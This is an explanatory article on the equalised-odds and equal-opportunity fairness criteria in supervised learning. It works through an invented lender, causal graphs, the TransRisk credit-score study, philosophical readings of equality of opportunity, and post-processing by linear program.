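# Equality of opportunity in supervised learning: equalised odds, equal opportunity and their limits when the causal structure is unknown

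## Background: error rates, scores and causal graphs

Equality of opportunity in supervised learning is a standard for judging whether an algorithm's predictions are fair to groups of people, such as races or sexes. In supervised learning, programmers fit a formula to past cases whose outcomes they know, then use it to forecast the outcomes of new ones. Banks use it to forecast which applicants will repay a loan, and some courts use it to forecast which defendants will offend again. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed comparing a predictor's error rates across groups. Their stricter criterion, equalised odds, requires the same error rates in every group, while the looser one, equal opportunity, requires this only among people whose actual outcome is favourable. They also proved that all tests of this type have a limit, because two situations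 that most people would judge differently can produce identical data. This section uses an invented lender to introduce most of the statistical and causal terms needed to follow both results.

### The lender's table

The lender has 2,000 applicants, half of them married and half single. Four letters describe each one.

- Y is the outcome: 1 if the applicant repays, 0 if the applicant defaults.
- A is the protected attribute, the group membership on which someone suspects unfairness. Here it is marital status, 1 for married and 0 for single. Most of the literature uses race or sex, but marital status makes the causal part easier to follow.
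- R is the score, a number that is higher for applicants who look likelier to repay.
- Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the yes-or-no prediction: 1 if the lender expects repayment and approves the loan, 0 if not.

Some lenders code default as 1, which swaps the meaning of every "positive" and "negative" below. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes this as a frequent source of confusion. In his lecture slides *Intro to observational fairness criteria*, Hardt (2017) calls the set-up a fragile abstraction because people misreport A or nobody records it, and Y is often a poor stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about.

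Suppose the lender's predictions turn out like this.

| | Married (A = 1) | Single (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 720 | 360 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 80 | 140 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 30 | 15 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 170 | 485 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

(A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The table assumes that problem away.)

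Each rate used later is one of these counts, or a sum of them, divided by another sum. The denominator is important because it determines which cases the rate describes.

| | Married | Single |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: repayers among all applicants | 800/1,000 = 80% | 500/1,000 = 50% |
| True positive rate: approved among repayers | 720/800 = 90% | 360/500 = 72% |
| False positive rate: approved among defaulters | 30/200 = 15% | 15/500 = 3% |
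| Precision: repayers among the approved | 720/750 = 96% | 360/375 = 96% |

The true and false positive rates start from what people do and ask how the lender classified them. Precision starts from the lender's decision and asks what people then did. A formula in Hardt's slides connects the two directions. With p for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate,

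precision = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

For married applicants, precision is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.03), or 96%. Precision depends on the base rate as well as the error rates, so this lender can have equal precision in two groups whose error rates differ.

### Moving the threshold

Most lenders compute a score R and approve everyone above a cut-off t, so that Ŷ = 1 when R > t. Suppose R runs from 0 to 1 and the table above uses t = 0.5. If the lender raises the cut-off to 0.7, it might approve only 480 of the 800 married repayers and 6 of the 200 married defaulters, for a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 3%. At 0.3 it might approve 776 repayers and 80 defaulters, for rates of 97% and 40%. Raising the cut-off therefore means approving fewer defaulters but also rejecting more repayers.

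Each of these pairs is a point on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. As t falls from 1 to 0, the point moves from the bottom left corner, where the lender approves nobody, to the top right, where it approves everybody, tracing the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. For a score that carries no information, the curve is the diagonal, and for a better score it bows towards the top left. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter.

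Each group has its own curve. Hardt and colleagues write the point for group a at cut-off t as

C_a(t) = ( Pr(R > t | A = a, Y = 0), Pr(R > t | A = a, Y = 1) ),

where the bar means "given that". The two curves need not coincide. In the example, a false positive rate of 3% goes with a true positive rate of 72% among single applicants and 60% among married ones, so this score sorts single applicants better at that point. The cut-offs differ too: the lender reaches 3% at t = 0.5 in one group and at t = 0.7 in the other.

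Two further criteria recur often enough to need definitions now. Demographic parity holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The lender approves 75% of married applicants and 37.5% of single ones, so it fails. Calibration across groups holds when a given score goes with the same chance of repayment whichever group the applicant belongs to:

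Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 0) = Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1) for every score r.

*Classification* calls this condition "sufficiency" and reserves "calibration by group" for a slightly stronger one, in which the chance of repayment at score r also equals r. Scores that meet the first condition can be relabelled to meet the second, so the difference matters little. Equal precision alone does not guarantee sufficiency. If the lender's yes-or-no decision is treated as a two-valued score, 96% of approved applicants repay in both groups, but among those refused, 32% of married people would have repaid, compared with 22% of single people.

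Anyone who knows the joint distribution of the data, meaning the share of people with each combination of values, can check either condition. In his slides, Hardt calls such criteria observational. Hardt and colleagues call an observational criterion oblivious if it uses only Y, A and the prediction or score. Equalised odds and the two criteria just defined are oblivious.

### Why deleting the attribute does not remove it

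Removing marital status from the application form, an approach known as fairness through unawareness, tends to fail because other features carry the same information. A joint bank account, the number of people in the household and the size of the grocery bill all help predict whether an applicant is married. Hardt and colleagues call these redundant encodings.

Features that are each only weakly related to group membership can together predict it accurately. *Classification* considers features that follow a bell curve in each group, with means that differ only slightly. If the gap is a fifth of a standard deviation and the features are independent within each group, one feature lets a guesser name the right group 54% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. A hundred features give 84%, and four hundred give about 98%. A browsing history easily contains that many. If a predictor trained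 with A made use of it, retraining without A will usually produce much the same function, because using the substitutes for A lowers the error. This can happen even if nobody intends it or knows that the substitutes exist. The chapter cites work that predicts a person's sex very accurately from photographs of the retina.

When the features are few and hand-picked, the substitutes may be weak. Even then, deletion can go wrong for a reason that is hard to see without a causal graph.

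### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes, since adding an intermediate variable may replace one arrow with two. A path is any chain of linked arrows, whichever way they point, and a directed path is one whose arrows all point the same way. The graph may not contain cycles, which are directed paths from a variable back to itself.

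Three arrangements of arrows matter most. In the lender's case, marriage may raise household income, which may raise the chance of approval (A → income → Ŷ). Income is then a mediator. Older applicants may be married more often and also have longer credit records that help them get approved (A ← age → Ŷ). Age is then a common cause, or confounder. If the lender approves people who have either a good income or large savings, the decision is a collider on the path income → Ŷ ← savings, because both arrows point into it.

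We can use these arrangements to name the routes by which a protected attribute A and a prediction Ŷ can become correlated. The direct path is the single arrow A → Ŷ, which is present if the lender's formula includes marital status. An indirect path runs through a mediator. A spurious path runs through a common cause, and is called spurious because nothing along it is an effect of A.

Conditioning on a variable means looking only at people who share a value of it. Among applicants with the same income, marriage can no longer affect approvals through income, so conditioning on a mediator blocks the path. Conditioning on a common cause also blocks the path, but conditioning on a collider opens a path that was blocked. Income and savings might be unrelated among all applicants, but among approved applicants a low income strongly suggests large savings, since something must have made up for the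 low income. Chiappa and Isaac (2019) state the full rule in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*. A set of conditioning variables blocks a path if the path has a non-collider that is in the set, or a collider that is not in the set and has no descendants in the set (descendants are the variables it affects, directly or through others). If the set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given the set.

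Colliders explain the second failure of deletion. Chiappa and Isaac's music-school example carries over to lending. Let A be marital status, M thrift, which nobody records, X an old credit rating, and Y repayment. Thrift raises both the rating and later repayment, and the clerks who set the rating marked single people down. The graph is A → X ← M → Y. The only path from A to Y runs through the collider X, so marital status has no bearing on repayment. But a lender who predicts from X is conditioning on it. In the simplest linear version, Y is the amount repaid, with Y = M and X = A + M, where A and M are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear prediction from X alone is X/2, which is (A + M)/2, so the forecast includes half of the clerks' bias. If the lender also has A, the best prediction is X − A, which is exactly M, so in this case the lender has to use the protected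 attribute to remove its influence.

Causal graphs also distinguish observing a variable from intervening on it. Pr(Y = 1 | A = 1) is the repayment rate among people who are married. Pr(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) is the rate that would follow if someone could set every applicant's status to married and leave all other mechanisms unchanged. On the graph, the intervention do(A = a) deletes the arrows that point into A, and with them any spurious path. If age is the only common cause and the data include it, we can still calculate the second rate by taking the repayment rate for married people at each age and averaging over the ages of all applicants.

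### Faithfulness

Under the blocking rule, two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked. Faithfulness is the assumption that the converse also holds, so that every independence in the data comes from blocked paths and none from effects that happen to cancel. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) retells the standard counterexample, from Hesslow (1976). Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects were of equal size, pill use and thrombosis would look unrelated even though pills affect thrombosis in both ways.

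*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) gives the algebra, which applies to the lender example once the variables are renamed. Here marriage (A) changes income (I) by α, so I = αA + e₁, and the amount repaid is Y = βI − αβA + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise. Substituting the first equation into the second cancels the terms in A and leaves Y = βe₁ + e₂. The data therefore show no association between A and Y, even though two open paths lead from A to Y.

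In linear models, the coefficients that cancel exactly form a set of measure zero, so coefficients drawn at random would essentially never cancel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats faithfulness as a methodological principle for preferring one graph over another, not as a truth about causation. The measure-zero argument is weaker for predictors, because people choose their coefficients. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group through one feature and penalises it through another until the approval rates match. An engineer who tunes a predictor to meet a fairness criterion may create such a cancellation on purpose.

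### One correlation, two graphs

The base rates of repayment given earlier are 80% for married applicants and 50% for single applicants. Suppose income, which is either high or low, accounts for the whole gap. Among both married and single applicants, 90% of high earners and 40% of low earners repay.

One possibility is that marriage raises household income (A → I → Y). Half the applicants are married, and 80% of the married have high incomes, compared with 20% of the single. The repayment rate is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% among the married and 50% among the single, as required. The other possibility is that people with high incomes are more likely to marry (A ← I → Y). Half the applicants have high incomes, and 80% of the high earners are married, compared with 20% of the low earners. Every combination of A, I and Y has the same probability in both versions. For instance, married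 high earners who repay make up 36% of applicants in each. In both, A and Y are correlated overall but not among people with the same income.

| | A → I → Y | A ← I → Y |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment among married applicants | 80% | 80% |
| Repayment among single applicants | 50% | 50% |
| Repayment under do(A = 1) | 80% | 65% |
| Repayment under do(A = 0) | 50% | 65% |

So the 30-point gap is either entirely an effect of marriage or not an effect of marriage at all. The data exclude some graphs, such as the one in which income is a collider, A → I ← Y, because marital status and repayment would then be uncorrelated. The reversed chain, A ← I ← Y, implies the same independence as the two remaining graphs, as Averin and colleagues note for the general case, and is ruled out only because repayment comes last. Records on another million applicants would not help to choose between the remaining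 two, since both graphs imply the same proportions, but a record of whether the wedding or the pay rise came first might.

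## The two criteria and what they do to credit decisions

Hardt and colleagues wanted a fairness test that didn't require answering causal questions, such as whether a person's wedding or pay rise came first. Their two criteria need only each person's group, predicted outcome and actual outcome.

### Equalised odds and equal opportunity

A prediction Ŷ satisfies equalised odds with respect to A and Y if Ŷ and A are independent given Y. Among people with the same actual outcome, in other words, knowing someone's group does not help to guess the prediction. If all three variables are either 0 or 1, the definition comes down to two equations:

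Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0).

The top equation makes the true positive rates equal, and the bottom one makes the false positive rates equal. Equal opportunity requires only the top equation. It makes sense only if Y = 1 is the favourable outcome, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. It places no condition on how a lender treats people who will default.

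The invented lender fails both criteria, since its true positive rates are 90% for married applicants and 72% for single ones, and its false positive rates are 15% and 3%. It would meet equal opportunity if it approved 450 of the 500 single repayers instead of 360, regardless of how many single defaulters it approved. To meet equalised odds at the married group's rates, it would also have to approve 75 of the 500 single defaulters instead of 15. Its approval rates would still differ, at 75% for married applicants and 52.5% for single ones. Equalised odds allows that gap because it comes entirely from the groups' different repayment rates.

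A score R satisfies equalised odds if R and A are independent given Y. This happens exactly when the groups' ROC curves coincide at every cut-off t, so that C₀(t) = C₁(t). Applying any one cut-off to all groups then gives a prediction that also satisfies equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues note that the definition also works for outcomes and protected attributes with more than two values.

A perfect predictor, with Ŷ = Y, always satisfies both criteria. So does a lender that refuses everybody, because its true and false positive rates are zero in every group. Both criteria limit how far groups may differ, but the incentive to predict well comes from the lender's interest in profit.

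### The case against equal approval rates

Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, was already a common criterion in 2016. Hardt and colleagues repeat two objections to it from *Fairness through Awareness*, a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues.

Demographic parity permits careless selection in one group. Suppose the lender has 1,000 married and 1,000 single applicants. It studies the married applicants closely and approves 500 who will all repay, then approves 500 single applicants at random, about half of whom will default. Demographic parity holds because the lender has approved 50% of each group. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a lender with few past records of single borrowers might be unable to do much better than choosing at random.

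Equalised odds rules this out, because the lender approves half of the single defaulters and none of the married ones. Equal opportunity gives less protection. If the lender still selects married applicants carefully but approves only 400 of the 800 repayers among them, and again chooses single applicants by lot, the true positive rate is 50% in both groups and equal opportunity holds. The objection therefore supports equalised odds more than equal opportunity.

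Demographic parity also rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. A lender that knew who would repay would want to approve 80% of married applicants and 50% of single ones. With 1,000 applicants in each group, equalising the rates at 65% would mean refusing 150 married people who would repay and approving 150 single people who would not. Any other common rate would also produce at least 300 mistakes. Hardt and colleagues argue that a perfect predictor can hardly be discriminatory, since it only reproduces what happens.

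Someone who thinks actual outcomes are themselves the result of injustice will not accept that argument. *Relative notions of fairness*, a later chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the best defence of demographic parity. Individuals differ in ability and ambition, but if those differences average out across large groups, a gap in outcomes is a sign that the groups had unequal opportunities in the past. On this view, the 30-point gap in repayment needs explaining before anyone uses it to justify a gap in lending. Whether to prefer equal error rates or equal approval rates depends largely on whether Y is an acceptable measure of who should get the loan.

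### What an oblivious test leaves out

A property of a prediction Ŷ or score R is oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of (Y, A, Ŷ) or (Y, A, R), respectively. For the lender's predictions, that joint distribution is the eight counts in the table of approvals and refusals, each divided by 2,000.

Hardt and colleagues give two reasons for working this way. Many scoring formulas and the data behind them are trade secrets, so outsiders can see only the scores and the outcomes. Even with the formula, judging whether a feature is fair to use requires either a subjective reading of the feature or a causal assumption about it. Dwork and colleagues had instead proposed requiring similar decisions for similar people. This avoids judging people by group averages, but it needs a measure of similarity suited to the task, which is hard to find.

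The drawback of oblivious tests is that they ignore the features. If one lender relies on records of past repayment and another on grocery bills, but both have the same eight counts, every oblivious test gives them the same result.

### Who pays for uncertainty

Hardt and colleagues also defend their criteria on grounds of incentives. Suppose a lender has few records of a small group, so its score predicts repayment poorly for that group. If the lender simply maximises profit, it may refuse many people in the group who would have repaid, because it cannot tell them from those who would not. Since the group is small, learning to tell them apart may cost the lender more than it would earn. The applicants then suffer for the lender's ignorance and can do nothing about it.

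Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of repayers in every group. Where its score is poor, it can do so only by lowering the cut-off and accepting more defaults. In the running example, suppose that raising the true positive rate for single applicants from 72% to 90% means approving 60 defaulters instead of 15. The lender pays for the 45 extra defaults. If it then collects better data and can recognise the same 450 repayers while approving only 15 defaulters, it avoids those losses. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision-maker, who can reduce it.

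Equalised odds gives a stronger incentive of the same kind. Every group must have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, so a score that predicts poorly for one small group limits how accurately the lender may classify everyone else. The lender's loss from neglecting a small group is therefore no longer proportional to the group's size.

This argument concerns what a profit-seeking lender would do, and Hardt and colleagues offer no evidence on how actual lenders respond. It also assumes that better data exist. *Relative notions of fairness* describes a case in which they do not. In this case, most defaults follow from sudden job loss, one group holds less secure jobs, and nobody can predict layoffs when the lender decides. Collecting more data would not equalise the error rates, and the lender would keep paying for uncertainty it cannot reduce. It might also pass the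 cost on to borrowers, a possibility the chapter raises for any case where decision-makers have to make up for disadvantage. If the gap in error rates is large and better data will not close it, the chapter suggests that the institution should perhaps stop basing the decision on predictions.

### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues applied the criteria to American credit scores to find out how much meeting them would cost a lender. The data came from a 2007 report to Congress, for which Federal Reserve staff combined credit records with demographic information from the Social Security Administration. The credit-reporting agency TransUnion drew anonymous records for 301,536 people in June 2003 and updated them in December 2004.

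The score R is the TransUnion TransRisk score, which runs from 300 to 850. A person counts as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account during the following 18 to 24 months, and Y = 1 means they did not default. The protected attribute is race, recorded as Asian, black, Hispanic or white non-Hispanic. Hardt and colleagues worked from the number of people in each group, the distribution of scores within it and the share of people at each score who did not default, so they did not need individual records.

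"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" considers a hypothetical lender that breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting. This figure comes from the score of 620 that many American lenders use as the cut-off for prime-rate loans, at which about 18% of people default on some account. To break even there, the lender must lose about 4.6 times (82/18) as much by approving a defaulter as by refusing someone who would not have defaulted.

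Hardt and colleagues compared five rules, each with the cut-offs that earn the most profit under it.

| Rule | How the lender sets the cut-off | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Separately for each group, at the score where 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for everybody, where 82% overall do not default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Separately, so that the same share of non-defaulters qualifies | 92.8% |
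| Equalised odds | Two scores per group with a lottery between them, so that the same share of non-defaulters and the same share of defaulters qualify | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Separately, so that the same share of all people qualifies | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity costs 7.2% of the maximum profit, compared with 30.2% for demographic parity. Among people who would not default, black people are much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people under either of the two rules at the top of the table. Under demographic parity, black non-defaulters qualify more easily than other non-defaulters. The cut-offs for equal opportunity, and the average cut-offs for equalised odds, lie between these extremes.

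Race-blind lending costs the lender little profit, but it guarantees very little fairness. Most people in the sample are white, so the most profitable single cut-off for the whole population is presumably close to the most profitable one for white borrowers, and a lender loses little by misjudging everyone else. Hardt and colleagues add that where other features redundantly encode race, the race-blind rule becomes the same as the maximum-profit rule.

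The Federal Reserve drew a different conclusion from the same records. According to the Daily Herald, its study found that credit-scoring models are not biased against any demographic group. The two results are compatible if bias means something different in each. A given score can indicate much the same risk in every group while a single cut-off still rejects a larger share of reliable borrowers in one group than in the others.

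### Why equalised odds costs more

Equalised odds costs 19.8% of the profit, more than twice as much as equal opportunity, because TransRisk scores sort white people more accurately than members of the other three groups. The white ROC curve is therefore the highest of the four. A lower curve means that the score is worse at telling a group's defaulters from the rest, not that the group defaults more often. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate for every group, which is the height on the graph, but lets each group have whatever false positive rate its own curve gives at that height. The lender can therefore turn away a larger share of white defaulters than of black defaulters and keep the profit. Under equalised odds, all four groups must be at the same point on the graph, and they can all reach only the points on or below the lowest curve, so the lender has to classify everyone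 as poorly as the group it classifies worst.

The invented lender meets equal opportunity because its true positive rate is 90% in both groups. It approves 450 single repayers and 60 single defaulters, and its false positive rate is 12% for single applicants and 15% for married ones. To meet equalised odds without changing anything for the married group, it must approve another 15 single defaulters and no additional repayers. The criterion prevents it from using information that would let it avoid those loans.

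Whether this extra equality is worth paying for depends on how much the second kind of error matters. Under equal opportunity in the credit study, white people who would default have a harder time getting loans than minority members who would default. Equalised odds removes this unfairness. *Relative notions of fairness* argues that the two errors usually differ in moral weight. In bail decisions, for example, it is worse to detain people in one group who would not have reoffended than to release people in another who would. Releasing future offenders endangers the public, but the danger depends mostly on how many there are, not on which group they come from. By that reasoning, equal opportunity captures most of what matters, and the main argument for equalised odds in lending is its stronger incentive.

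Equalised odds also makes the lender more cautious overall, and Hardt and colleagues found that non-defaulters in every group had a slightly harder time getting loans. Philosophers call this kind of result levelling down, since it achieves equality partly by making people worse off and nobody better off. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, lists levelling down among the standing criticisms of group fairness criteria and points out that most such criteria ignore what happens to people after the decision.

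The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts of what a bank would lose. At the 620 cut-off, about 2% of individual new loans default, while 18% of people default on at least one account. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because a higher default rate makes the difference between their two criteria easier to see. The figures also depend on the 82% break-even point and the existing score, and they would improve with a better score.

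They also cover a single round of lending. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) uses the same Federal Reserve data to follow borrowers beyond one round. Black applicants again have lower scores on average and face more rejections under the policy that is best for the lender. In one experiment, scores fall only when someone defaults, and they never rise. The lender's accuracy then improves while black applicants' qualifications decline. A rule that does well on accuracy in one round can therefore leave a group with worse scores in the next.

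### How far the name fits

Political philosophers had argued about equality of opportunity for decades before 2016, and they mean several things by it. Heidari, Loi and colleagues set out the main meanings in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models of Equality of Opportunity* and ask which of them the statistical criteria match.

On the libertarian version of equality of opportunity, a lender may use any information, including race, as long as it violates nobody's rights. Formal equality of opportunity requires the lender to judge applicants only on relevant qualifications, however they acquired them. Heidari and colleagues equate this with deleting the protected attribute. Substantive versions also require fair access to the qualifications themselves. The best known is by the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people with the same talent and willingness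 to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their background. Luck egalitarians object that background also affects how much effort people make. One of their proposals is to compare each person's effort with that of others from the same background.

An example from Heidari and colleagues shows how these last two views differ. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. If education stands for effort, the Rawlsian view gives Alice and Bob equal job prospects. The luck egalitarian proposal gives Alice the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education among applicants of their own sex.

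Economists have put the Rawlsian view into a formula. Let c be a person's circumstances, e everything for which we may hold them responsible (called "effort" for short), and u the benefit they receive. Equality of opportunity holds if the distribution F of benefits depends on effort alone:

F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e) for all circumstances c and c′ and every level of effort e.

Heidari and colleagues apply this to prediction. Circumstances become the features people should not be held accountable for, such as race. The benefit a person deserves, d, replaces effort, and u becomes a − d, where a is the benefit the person actually gets. If the actual benefit is the prediction and the deserved benefit is the true outcome, then a = Ŷ and d = Y. Among people with the same Y, the difference Ŷ − Y then has the same distribution in every group exactly when Ŷ does, which is the condition for equalised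 odds.

The result depends on setting d = Y, which assumes that everyone with the same true outcome is equally deserving. Other assumptions give other criteria under the same formula, such as demographic parity if everyone deserves the same benefit and d is therefore constant. The framework therefore cannot show that equalised odds is the right criterion. It is useful because it turns a dispute about statistics into one about what people deserve, which can be argued case by case.

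The assumption is doubtful in lending. If two borrowers are equally careful and one loses a job in a recession, their outcomes differ, but it is hard to see how one is less deserving than the other. Heidari and colleagues give an example from criminal law, which punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take even though only some of them cause an accident. They also warn that true outcomes may reflect past injustice, and conclude that equalised odds is a valid measure only after someone has checked the assumption for the case at hand.

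The labels are also awkward, because the weaker criterion has the philosophical name. Equalised odds matches the Rawlsian formula, while the criterion that Hardt and colleagues named equal opportunity meets it only for people with Y = 1.

Rawls's principle also covers much more of a person's life than a loan decision. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) stresses that the principle is about the chance to develop qualifications from childhood onwards, although it too lists equalised odds among the criteria that express the principle. *Relative notions of fairness* gives the example of schooling, where the principle would require good schools for rich and poor children alike but would not determine whom a particular college admits. The chapter places equal error rates closer to a middle position, on which decision-makers should make some allowance for past injustice, but concludes that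 these rates have no direct relationship to any single moral principle.

The lending example supports this more cautious reading. Suppose that fewer single applicants repay because they went to worse schools and ended up in worse jobs. Equal opportunity protects the 500 who would repay anyway. It does nothing for those who could have repaid with a better education, the people Rawls's principle is meant to help. The name "equal opportunity" fits best if it means only that people who are equally likely to succeed today should have equal chances today.

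### Neither proof of fairness nor proof of unfairness

Hardt and colleagues recommend using their criteria to discover and measure possible problems. Someone who knows the field must then investigate these problems and check whether the recorded outcome is reliable. They write that meeting equalised odds, or any other oblivious measure, does not conclusively prove that a system is fair, nor does failing it prove that the system is unfair.

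A lender can easily meet the criteria and still be plainly unfair. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that none of the usual criteria changes if a random half of one group decides not to apply. A bank that meets equalised odds could discourage single people from applying without changing the error rates among those who still applied. Conversely, the lender facing unpredictable layoffs would fail the criteria even if it used all the relevant information honestly. Its unequal error rates would come from a difference in job security that it did not create, though one group's reliable borrowers would still be refused more often than the other's.

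## Adjusting a trained predictor to meet the criteria

Hardt and colleagues propose a method called post-processing for a lender whose predictor fails one of the criteria. The lender keeps the trained predictor and changes some of its decisions, depending on each applicant's group, which takes less work than training a new predictor. To work out which decisions to change, the lender needs past data on groups, predictions and outcomes. After that, it needs only each new applicant's group and prediction, not the features behind the prediction.

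### The linear program

Suppose a new lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and half of each group would repay. The lender's predictor has a false positive rate of 30% and a true positive rate of 80% in group 0, and rates of 20% and 60% in group 1. Its accuracy, the share of people it classifies correctly, is therefore 75% in group 0 and 70% in group 1.

An adjusted decision may depend only on the group and the original prediction, so the lender has four numbers to choose. For each group a, let k_a be the probability of keeping a positive prediction and f_a the probability of flipping a negative prediction to positive. In group 0, 30% of defaulters start with a positive prediction and 70% with a negative one, while 80% of repayers start with a positive and 20% with a negative. The new rates are therefore

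FPR = 0.3k₀ + 0.7f₀ and TPR = 0.8k₀ + 0.2f₀.

For group 1 they are

FPR = 0.2k₁ + 0.8f₁ and TPR = 0.6k₁ + 0.4f₁.

If k₀ = 1 and f₀ = 0, nothing changes, and group 0 stays at (0.3, 0.8) on the ROC graph. Refusing everybody moves it to (0, 0), approving everybody moves it to (1, 1), and reversing every decision moves it to (0.7, 0.2). These four points are the corners of a parallelogram. The lender can reach any point inside it by setting k₀ and f₀ between 0 and 1, and Hardt and colleagues proved that no adjustment of this kind can reach a point outside it. Group 1 has its own parallelogram, with corners at (0, 0), (0.2, 0.6), (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.4).

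Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie where the parallelograms overlap. Within the overlap, the lender wants the point with the lowest expected loss, which is

cost of a false positive × Pr(approved and defaults) + cost of a false negative × Pr(refused and would repay).

The loss and all the constraints are linear in k₀, f₀, k₁ and f₁, so this is a linear program in four variables, which standard software solves almost instantly.

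With two groups, the problem is also easy to solve by hand. If both kinds of error count equally, the best point is the one where TPR − FPR is largest, because half of each group repays. The upper edge of group 0's parallelogram starts along the line TPR = (8/3) × FPR. The upper edge of group 1's, once past (0.2, 0.6), follows TPR = 0.5 + 0.5 × FPR. These lines cross at a false positive rate of 3/13 and a true positive rate of 8/13. This crossing is the optimum because the upper edge of the overlap has a slope of at least 8/3 to its left, where moving right adds more to the true positive rate than to the false positive rate, and a slope of only 1/2 to its right, where moving right adds less.

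To reach it, the lender keeps each positive prediction in group 0 with probability 10/13 and otherwise refuses the applicant. In group 1, it keeps every positive prediction and approves each applicant with a negative prediction with probability 1/26. Accuracy is then 9/13, or 69.2%, in both groups.

Equal opportunity requires only that the two groups have the same true positive rate. The solution with the lowest expected loss leaves group 1 unchanged and keeps three-quarters of the positive predictions in group 0, which gives group 0 a false positive rate of 0.225 and a true positive rate of 0.6.

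| | Unadjusted | Equalised odds | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0: repayers approved, of 500 | 400 | 308 | 300 |
| Group 0: defaulters approved, of 500 | 150 | 115 | 113 |
| Group 0: accuracy | 75% | 69.2% | 68.8% |
| Group 1: repayers approved, of 500 | 300 | 308 | 300 |
| Group 1: defaulters approved, of 500 | 100 | 115 | 100 |
| Group 1: accuracy | 70% | 69.2% | 70% |

### Equality by making predictions worse

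These results look bad. Under equalised odds, predictions become less accurate for both groups. Ninety-two reliable borrowers in group 0 lose their loans, while eight in group 1 gain loans. Under equal opportunity, a hundred reliable borrowers in group 0 lose their loans and nobody in group 1 gains anything.

This is the levelling down that critics of group fairness object to, and Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) make the fullest case against it in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They object to making the better-off group worse off when doing so closes the gap but doesn't help the worse-off group. They blame the way the field measures fairness, because if the only measure is the difference between groups, a correction can only target that difference. They consider levelling down especially hard to defend in medicine, where a missed cancer harms the patient just as much whatever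 happens to other groups.

Their alternative is to require a minimum rate in every group rather than equal rates. Suppose the lender must approve at least 80% of the repayers in each group. Group 0 already meets this. In group 1, the lender would have to approve half of the 600 people it now refuses, adding 100 repayers and 200 defaulters. Accuracy in group 1 would fall to 60%, and the lender would make 650 mistakes overall, compared with about 613 under the version of equal opportunity with the fewest mistakes and 550 with no adjustment.

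The true positive rates would then be 80% in both groups, so this solution also satisfies equal opportunity. The lender lowers group 0's rate instead only because that gives a smaller total loss when both mistakes count equally. If refusing a repayer counted as 1.5 times as bad as approving a defaulter, the same linear program would leave group 0 unchanged and raise group 1's rate to 80%. Commercial lenders usually have the opposite priorities, since a default costs them more than a missed customer. Equalised odds is less flexible, because raising group 1's true positive rate to 80% would give it a false positive rate of 60%, and the lender would have to approve another 150 defaulters in group 0 to match it.

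Hardt and colleagues reply that a lender should adjust its predictor only when it can no longer improve its features and data. If better data raised group 1 to the same rates as group 0, both criteria would hold with no adjustment and nobody would lose a loan. The lender would also have the stronger incentive described earlier, because better data would prevent about 115 mistakes under equalised odds, compared with 50 without any fairness requirement.

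That is a good reason to treat the adjustment as a last resort, but it doesn't help the 92 people refused by lottery in the meantime. If no better data exist, the lottery will continue indefinitely.

### Starting from a score

Some of the waste in the example arises because the lender starts with only a yes-or-no prediction. It can't tell a borderline positive from a safe one, so it treats them alike in the lottery. If it has a score, it can confine the lottery to applicants near the cut-off.

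For a score, the region that a group can reach is the convex hull of its ROC curve, which is the smallest region without dents that contains the curve. Hardt and colleagues leave out points below the diagonal because they are worse than guessing. The lender again looks for the best point in the overlap of all the groups' regions. As in the credit study, the lowest curve sets the limit, once any dents are filled in.

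If a group's curve lies above the chosen point, a single cut-off can't produce that point, because it only produces points on the curve. The lender instead uses two cut-offs for that group, approving everyone above the upper one, refusing everyone below the lower one and flipping a (possibly weighted) coin for those in between.

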